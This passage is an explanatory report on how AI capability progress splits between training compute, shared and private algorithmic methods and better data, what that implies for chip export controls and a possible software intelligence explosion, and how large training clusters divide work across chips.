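The compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one, which fits the classification but doesn't show any benefit. The compute-independent methods fit less well. Using all three together gave a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model but only 1.80 in the larger one. If the gain kept shrinking as models grew, these methods would help small developers most, and "independent" would be the wrong word for them. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The team also stopped every run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run, so the results may reflect how quickly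 a model learns early on more than how well it performs after full training.

Counting FLOP also misses speedups like FlashAttention, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without changing the number of operations.

A scale-independent method helps a rival with few chips in the same proportion as a developer with a large cluster, but a scale-dependent one helps the rival much less and may not help it at all. A rival that stole the Chinchilla result but had only 10^19 FLOP of compute would have gained practically nothing from it.

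But a method can depend on scale without needing a frontier cluster. At the speed assumed earlier, a hundred H100s could complete a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in under four days, so anyone who can rent that many can get nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Scale dependence makes chip controls more effective only if some methods' gains keep growing up to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, which a restricted developer can't reach. The slopes measured so far give some reason to expect this, but none of these experiments came close to that scale.

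### Better data

Neither study ran experiments on data, though much of the progress may have come from better data. The 2024 estimate can't separate the gains from better text from the gains from using the same text better. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text accounted for more of the progress, but also saw signs that real algorithmic changes had begun to contribute more.

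Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They took one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on fairly easy questions, since losses on different collections of text aren't comparable. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The joint saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold, so here too the gains overlapped.

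Data filtering is itself know-how, so this doesn't reduce the importance of methods, but it does change who benefits. A small model has too little capacity to waste on low-quality text, whereas a large one may do better with more text, even if the average quality is lower. Patel and Han therefore suspect that careful filtering matters less at the frontier, and Forethought cites a study's claim that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, filtering becomes less useful as scale grows, the opposite of the transformer, and helps developers with few chips most.

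Patel and Han also argue that small experiments can understate the value of the recipes. Many changes to architecture don't save FLOP but stop a very large run from breaking down, so an experiment at 10^19 FLOP would miss their main benefit. A developer who can't afford the large run can't get that benefit.

Scale can't explain all of the progress either. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its review though training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

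### After pretraining

The evidence on post-training is much thinner, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI's review lists estimated compute savings of 5-fold to 30-fold for individual techniques, and about 10-fold on certain science and mathematics tests for the early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models also use far more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the saving in training.

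The benefit of reinforcement learning probably depends on scale. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds at the task, and Forethought notes that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the best share of the compute budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. This suggests that the best share rises as the budget grows, although these models are tiny by current standards. Forethought concludes that there is no conclusive evidence yet.

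### Why the yearly rates disagree

Other researchers have estimated the rate from published models in different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill and two colleagues, 2025) uses the length of tasks that models can complete. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The figures in the first and fourth rows below come from Epoch AI's review.

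| Estimate | Evidence | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small retrained models, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small retrained models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores of published models | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
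| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | about 3.5-fold |
| Scher | Compute to match an existing capability | 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the average |

The low figures come from experiments that hold most things fixed and leave out post-training. The high ones come from comparing finished models, which mixes differences between companies with progress over time. Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all estimates of that kind. In the review, Ho weighed the low and high figures and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

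Estimates of the saving differ even for a fixed target, such as matching GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The program nanochat can now train a model that does so for $73, whereas the original cost about $43,000. Byrnes roughly divides that 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware and 100-fold from software and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead measures GPT-2's level by pretraining loss, and attributes a 700-fold saving to algorithmic progress alone.

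Ho admits that his own guess, a 10-fold gain in efficiency each year, looks odd over long periods. It would make DeepSeek's V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two designs don't differ nearly that much. Part of the explanation may be distillation and other training on text that a stronger model wrote. Researchers usually count only the compute that went into the smaller model, so whatever it learned from the larger one looks like a gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute, but that saving depended on someone else having already trained the teacher.

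## Is a developer's lead explained by its compute or by its private methods?

A developer's lead comes mostly from its compute, according to the one large study that separates compute from private methods, but that study has little data on the leading companies. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress don't answer the question because they combine methods the whole field uses with methods one company keeps to itself. In that study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of method using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

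### Splitting a score into parts

They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and adjusted it so that random guessing scores zero. Because no score can pass 100%, they converted the scores into log-odds, the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong. (A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2.) Then they fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

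The period term is the same for all models within each of three periods, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer term is the same for all of a company's models and represents its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to a model's log-odds. A developer whose models score 0.789 higher than their compute and date would predict is therefore doing as well as if it had ten times the compute. In general,

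compute multiplier = 10^(term / 0.789)

Microsoft's term is 1.407, which means it uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as the baseline group of small developers and could match their models with about a sixtieth of the compute. Nvidia has the highest multiplier, about 61, and DeepSeek has the lowest of the ten major developers, 2.3. Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period and the last. Among models from the same developer, even after adjusting for their dates, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

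But compute varied even more. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% with about 5,000 times the compute. The table splits that rise in score into its parts, in log-odds, and does the same for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

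| Part | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The top score rose less than compute alone would have raised it, because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards.

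Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute in the first period and 88% in the last, which they summarise as 80–90%. The coefficients reproduce those percentages if compute is measured from a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, the size of a toy model. With a baseline that low, compute accounts for most of almost any large model's score, so the change over time in the table is more informative than the percentages.

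### Small models and know-how

The last column shows why know-how matters more below the frontier. In these years, a company that wanted the best model could increase its compute thousands of times over, but its efficiency only several times. A company aiming for a fixed score could use better methods in place of compute. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

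Experiments on small models also take little compute, so a developer can try many training recipes and keep the best. Mertens and colleagues suggest this as one reason developers of smaller models might be more efficient, though the tendency in their data is not statistically significant.

Some of the contrast comes from how the models were picked. The highest scorer in a period is usually a very large model, and the smallest model to pass a threshold is usually an unusually efficient one. Distillation also makes small models appear to need less training compute than they do, as it did with DistilBERT. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The study's figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 FLOP, roughly matches the compute for that last training step alone.

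### Problems with the estimates

The estimates are least precise for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's developer term gives a multiplier of about 10, but the uncertainty range is roughly 0.2 to over 500. The terms for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise, because the data include only a few models from each. The finding that private methods contributed little to GPT-4.5 therefore depends on a very uncertain estimate.

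The compute figures are also uncertain. OpenAI doesn't publish them, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for 16 models. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest run that Epoch AI knew of more than a year later. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than that run, compute grew at most 630-fold, which would still account for most of the rise in the top score.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates and found that compute was still the largest contributor. The best model in that version is DeepSeek's V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. However, they calculated compute from parameter counts and seem to have included all 671 billion of V3's parameters, although V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion for each token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, at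 4 × 10^24 FLOP. On that figure, V3 used only about 5 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, which at 0.789 per tenfold increase explains less than a third of the improvement. Most of the improvement would then have come from better methods and data, possibly including text that other models wrote. This is only a rough check, because correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change the 0.789.

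The 0.789 is also an average over models of very different sizes. The figure is 1.10 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.47 for the larger half. Errors in the compute estimates may have lowered the second figure. But if 0.47 is right, even a 5,000-fold increase in compute explains only about two-thirds of the rise to GPT-4.5. Compute was probably still the largest single contributor, but the data can't support an estimate as precise as 80–90%.

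The developer term includes the effects of good data, skilled engineering and access to a stronger model to learn from, as well as secret methods. It also stays fixed for the whole period, so if a company discovered something in 2024 that improved only its later models, much of the benefit would be counted in the remainder. The 41-fold spread within companies could partly reflect secret methods, or it could mostly reflect fine-tuning, since about 770 of the models derive from 211 base models.

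A more basic difficulty is that the study compares the best model of 2025 with the best of 2023, not two leaders at the same moment. If OpenAI and Anthropic train with similar amounts of compute, compute can't explain why one of them is ahead, even if it explains much of both their scores. The biggest run also doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4, the largest run it knew of, was probably inefficient for its size. Epoch still judges compute to be the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that efficiency can make up for having a tenth of the compute. These views are consistent if a tenfold shortage is very hard to overcome but methods decide the order among companies whose compute is within a factor of two or three.

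### Leads that came from methods

The data end in March 2025, before companies put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 already scored close to the exam's maximum. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. Including them makes frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though compute still contributes most. The omission matters more for later progress, since Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

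Anthropic's progress in 2026 is the best recent evidence that something besides training compute can put a company ahead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

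Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it has knowledge that would help its rivals.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to help from AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half once one counts the extra chips that Anthropic would have bought for experiments. If so, the company's lead still comes partly from compute, but from compute used for experiments rather than for final training runs.

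nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), offered a simpler explanation in a comment added in November 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI overtook everyone else. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace doubled as well. Perhaps both companies benefited from the same method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic just got it working later. If so, one method gave OpenAI a lead that lasted about a year, which is a long time in this industry but hardly permanent.

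### How a small budget could catch up

A lead in compute may not be permanent either. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually build models nearly as good as the best, even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially.

They start from a scaling law for loss,

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the floor. Now suppose that a leader and a follower each begin with $1,000 of compute, about 10^20 FLOP. Better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year without any extra spending. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

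The leader and the follower both start with a loss 0.85 above the floor. After three years the leader has 45 times the follower's compute and its loss is 0.20 lower, about the largest the gap gets. After ten years it has roughly 340,000 times the follower's compute, but its loss is only 0.09 lower. By then the leader is so close to the floor that more compute hardly helps, while the follower still has room to improve and does so without spending more. With the 2020 scaling law, whose exponent is only 0.057, the gap peaks after nine or ten years instead of three.

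The follower can make this progress without spending more only if the leader's methods spread. If the leader kept every new algorithm secret and the follower found none of its own, the follower would have only the 1.4-fold yearly gain from better chips, and the gap after ten years would be 0.49. If the follower got every new algorithm but no better chips, the gap would be 0.16. In this model, losing access to new algorithms sets the follower back much more than losing access to better chips. But that result depends on the 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms, which comes from the disputed estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If much of that gain depends on scale, a developer with $1,000 would miss most of it even with access to the methods.

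The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best commercial models with those costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro had narrowed considerably. When they compared models by number of parameters, the gap looked constant or even growing. Customers benefit from the narrower gap at low prices, but it doesn't show that small developers are catching up, because a company with a very large cluster can also train a model that is cheap to use.

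The paper leaves open whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning. The floor applies to predicting human text, but a model that learns by trial and error can go beyond what people have written.

### Measures on which the gap closes

A year later, an overlapping team found that the conclusion depends on how one measures performance. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that if both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, the gap must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit, because both approach the same limit, though the leader gets there first. The result applies to loss and to every exam with a top score of 100%.

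On a measure with no upper limit, the gap usually persists. Whether it does depends on how fast the measure grows compared with log log C, where C is compute. When compute grows exponentially, log C grows linearly, about twice as fast for the leader in the example above. Taking a second logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference. The gap therefore settles at a constant on a measure that grows like log log C, closes on one that grows more slowly, and widens on one that grows much faster.

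Measures of both kinds can describe the same skill. Imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every hour and wants each hour's work to be right, which can't happen more than 100% of the time. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can manage, and jobs can always get longer. The paper includes a projection for each, in which the follower moves along the leader's path at 55% of the speed. Its constants give these values for the start of each year:

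| Measure | Leader, 2027 | Follower, 2027 | Leader, 2035 | Follower, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 87% | 53% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| Length of task it completes half the time | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 121,000 hours | 217 hours |

These numbers illustrate the mathematics and aren't forecasts. By 2035, the first engineer would barely notice which model was doing the work. The second could give the leader's model a job that would take a person about 60 years, but could give the follower's model only a job that would take a person five or six weeks.

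This has already happened in chess. Engines keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so people need a supercomputer only if they want to beat the best engine.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the effect of chip controls depends on whether a capability has a limit. If it does, as with reliably guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, controls only delay a rival that still gets some benefit from better hardware and methods. That delay could still be long, because the gap on a limited measure grows before it shrinks. If more is always better, as it may be for the number of targets an attacker can hit or the speed of an attack, controls can keep the rival behind for as long as the controls hold.

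## Does finding better algorithms itself take compute?

Finding better algorithms does take compute, usually far more than the final training run. Outsiders have broken down research computing costs for only three AI companies, and at each one the runs that produced released models accounted for less than a quarter of the total.

### Why ideas need testing

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a neural network will help, so they have to train one model with the change and another without it, then compare the two. Most changes do little or nothing. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five people from leading AI companies, one researcher guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. Developers don't know beforehand which those will be, so they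 have to spend compute on the others too.

Testing a technique on small models takes less compute, but the results can be misleading about larger ones. One interviewee explained that training a model towards the answers people prefer works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Going by the experiments of Gundlach, Sanderson and their colleagues, a developer who tested only tiny models would also have underrated the transformer and rejected sparse attention. Small tests can also lead developers to overrate a technique, since one that helps a small model may help a large one less.

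Developers test ideas in stages, at increasing scale. In a hypothetical example, a developer tries 100 ideas using a thousandth of the final run's compute for each, then the best ten using a twentieth each, then the best two using a quarter each. The 100 small tests together use a tenth as much compute as the final run, and the 12 larger tests together use as much as the final run.

Epoch AI points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips. This is only weak evidence that discovery takes compute, because rich companies can also attract talent with higher pay. OpenAI pays junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

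### How developers divide their computing

The best figures come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), disclosed their research computing bills when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what each company's released models had cost to train, using the FLOP in each run, likely chip utilisation and a chip rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

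| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, but this slightly understates it because the total would still include the research behind those models.

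Besides experiments, the remainder covers generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the useful computation than of the spending, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

Even so, the size of a final training run is a poor guide to how much compute a model took to develop. If Anthropic divides its budget as OpenAI did in 2024, the Claude models that each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train may have depended on research computing that cost about ten times as much as the final runs. A follower that learns from the leaders which ideas work should be able to skip some of that research. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

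### Can more researchers take the place of chips?

A developer that is short of chips for experiments might hire more researchers, who could choose its experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* was the first attempt to measure how well this works. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that companies buy whichever mix of research compute and staff is cheapest, which in the CES formula means that

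ln(research compute / staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

The main estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which would make researchers and chips strong substitutes.

A second version of the estimate allows for the possibility that useful experiments must grow as frontier models do. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that could be run with it, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute in a frontier training run. The elasticity then falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

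The same facts can make compute and researchers look like substitutes or complements, depending on whether experiments have to grow with frontier runs. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves relative to wages, frontier runs become ten times larger, and a company gives each researcher ten times as much compute. If experiments can stay the same size, compute got cheaper and the company bought much more of it per researcher, as a firm would if it could easily swap one input for the other. If experiments have to grow with frontier runs, each one now costs five times as much relative to wages, yet the company still runs just as many per researcher, as if it couldn't do without them.

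Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Version | Main | 2020 onwards | DeepMind only | Compute priced differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 1.49 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | −0.77 | −0.01 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below one, so researchers and chips are not always substitutes even in the first version.

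A worse problem is that companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that everything other than final runs cost OpenAI about nine times as much as the final runs that year. The two sources may define training differently, and a wrong ratio would change only the constant if the true ratio stayed the same. But assuming a fixed ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whatever their price. Companies then appear to run just as many experiments when the price rises, as if they couldn't replace them. The assumption therefore biases the second version towards the result it gave, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

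The most helpful evidence would be a record of how much compute each company used for research each year, broken down by experiment size, along with a count of its researchers rather than all its staff. It would also help to know how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, and whether researchers are getting better at predicting this. If tests at a thousandth of frontier size are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests as they could at full size. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials, which could avoid much of the guesswork by giving some teams more chips and others more people.

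### The argument over the bottleneck

Most people who argue about this number want to know whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would probably stop one early. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7.

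Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, in this case, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make algorithms improve only about 6 times as fast as today, assuming compute and labour have equal weight and compute stays fixed. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. It is 2 times today's speed at an elasticity of 0.5, 32 times at 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91, and at 1 there is no ceiling.

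Forethought thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and gives many reasons to distrust figures from manufacturing. Economists usually estimate these figures where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten. The figures also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. AI companies also learn a lot from tiny models, far more than a factory could learn from making tiny washing machines.

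A more important reply is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu's second version suggests an objection, which is that only experiments near the frontier count, and their number doesn't rise because the frontier run also benefits from the better methods. Forethought responds that, by this reasoning, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the previous ten years, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed.

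That is not a strong point, because no one has measured algorithmic progress well. Old methods such as the transformer seem to bring larger gains at larger scale, so new discoveries could have slowed down without the usual estimates showing it.

The CES formula may also be the wrong tool. It describes how this year's inputs combine into this year's output, while an intelligence explosion would depend on this year's discoveries making next year's inputs more productive. Economists usually describe that kind of feedback with an equation such as

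yearly change in A = constant × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

where A is the quality of the methods. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The other exponent, λ, is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

Whitfill and Wu use the CES formula to supply the research effort in this equation. If the elasticity is above one, AI researchers can set off an explosion when φ + λ is greater than 1. If it is below one, they can do so only when φ is greater than 1, in which case human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion without AI. But this second condition assumes a fixed supply of experiments. If better methods reduce the compute needed for useful experiments, both inputs grow together and the elasticity matters much less. So the feedback equation leaves open the question about near-frontier experiments.

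Researchers who run the experiments hold views somewhere in the middle. In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and they guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. In the CES formula with equal weights, the ends of that range correspond to elasticities of 0.5 and about 0.93. Both are below one, but 20 times faster progress would still transform the field. Forethought itself estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

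### When AI does the research

AI agents already do some of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how often they finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents.

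Cheap labour of this kind could make chips scarcer, because agents can write experiments faster than a cluster can run them. One of Forethought's interviewees said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to training and experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity in the same week, which suggests that people had plenty of other work they wanted to run.

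The other possibility is that AI labour gets more out of each experiment. Agents could catch subtle bugs, watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early. The interviewees expected this to help small experiments most, since the main resource those use is coding time. They disagreed about the size of the overall gain. One thought that good researchers already choose their experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do, while another expected large gains from avoiding badly conceived experiments.

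Both effects are probably real, though there is little evidence on which is stronger. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot. At Anthropic, according to *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026), staff informally guessed that AI tools had made them 12 times as productive, while METR found that progress had roughly doubled. With equal weights and no unusual growth in compute, these figures would imply an elasticity of about 0.55, well into the range where compute is a bottleneck. If staff overestimated their productivity gain, the true elasticity is higher.

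AI labour also runs on chips. The interviewers' scenario set this aside by giving the company enough extra compute for all the copies. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. EconoTimes reports that by October the median was $2,400 and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same steep growth. At $2,400 a day, a thousand researchers would use about $600 million a year, a little over 1% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. Six more doublings would raise their use to $38 billion. List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, and the median understates average use, but growth at this pace would soon leave agents and experiments competing for the same chips.

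This changes what a high elasticity would mean for a rival. Today a company with few chips can still have many good researchers, whose labour doesn't depend on chips. If AI did all the research, chips would supply both the labour and the experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could then run a tenth as many AI researchers of the same quality and a tenth as many experiments, so it would have a tenth of the research effort at any elasticity. Epoch AI likewise expects that running more of the best AIs could widen the leaders' advantage even if the gap in compute stays the same.

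Chips may therefore matter both for training a model and for finding the methods to train it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses the feedback equation with experiment compute as the only research input, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Under this assumption, the quality of a developer's methods grows in the long run in proportion to its experiment compute raised to the power λ/(1 − φ). The paper estimates that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year and that OpenAI's research and training compute grew at a similar pace, so the power is roughly one.

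On those numbers, a developer working alone with a tenth of the leader's compute would end up with methods about a tenth as efficient, and so about a hundredth of the leader's effective compute. Human researchers would narrow that gap, according to the paper's appendix. Access to the leader's methods would reduce it to tenfold, the difference in compute alone.

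## What know-how does it take to run a very large cluster?

Running a very large cluster requires knowing how to divide one calculation among thousands of chips, keep them busy while they exchange results, and recover quickly when one breaks. A developer without a large cluster has little use for this know-how, so it complements chips.

Engineers measure much of the know-how needed to run a very large cluster by utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. For a developer with 100,000 chips, raising utilisation from 30% to 45% would be equivalent to adding 50,000 chips at the old rate. The same improvement would give a developer with 1,000 chips the equivalent of 500 more.

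### One training step

Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that the usual rule for adjusting weights needs about six times as much memory as the weights, in addition to the weights themselves. Just holding the model in memory during training therefore takes about 71 H100s.

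So developers split the work, usually in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism cuts up the calculation inside each layer, so that several chips share every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, and the text passes through them like a car on an assembly line. Context parallelism cuts long passages into segments. In a mixture-of-experts model, expert parallelism puts the specialised blocks on different chips and sends each token to whichever chips hold the blocks it needs. Data parallelism repeats the whole arrangement, so that several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train on different text. For the last stage of Llama 3's pretraining, according to *RAPID-LLM* (2025), Meta split each layer 8 ways, the text 16 ways and the layers into 16 stages, and ran 8 copies of the result:

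8 × 16 × 16 × 8 = 16,384 chips

A training step begins when each copy of the model receives its share of a batch of text. The text passes forward through the layers to produce predictions, and corrections pass backward through the same layers. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies add their corrections together over the network, and every copy uses the total to adjust its weights. The copies then match again, and the next step can start. On Meta's largest cluster a step takes about 20 seconds, so a two-month run has a few hundred thousand steps.

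Engineers need to decide which chips do which part of the work, because messages take longer to travel longer distances. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, compared with delays within a rack, delays in Meta's network are 7 times as long between racks, 15 times as long between zones of a building and 30 times as long between buildings. Chips that share a layer have to exchange results in the middle of every layer, so engineers usually keep them inside one server. Copies of the model can sit in different buildings, because most of their corrections can travel while the chips are still calculating.

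### Why larger clusters lose more time

At the start and end of every step, some stages of the pipeline have nothing to do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the project, gives the loss as

idle time / working time = (stages − 1) / (V × M)

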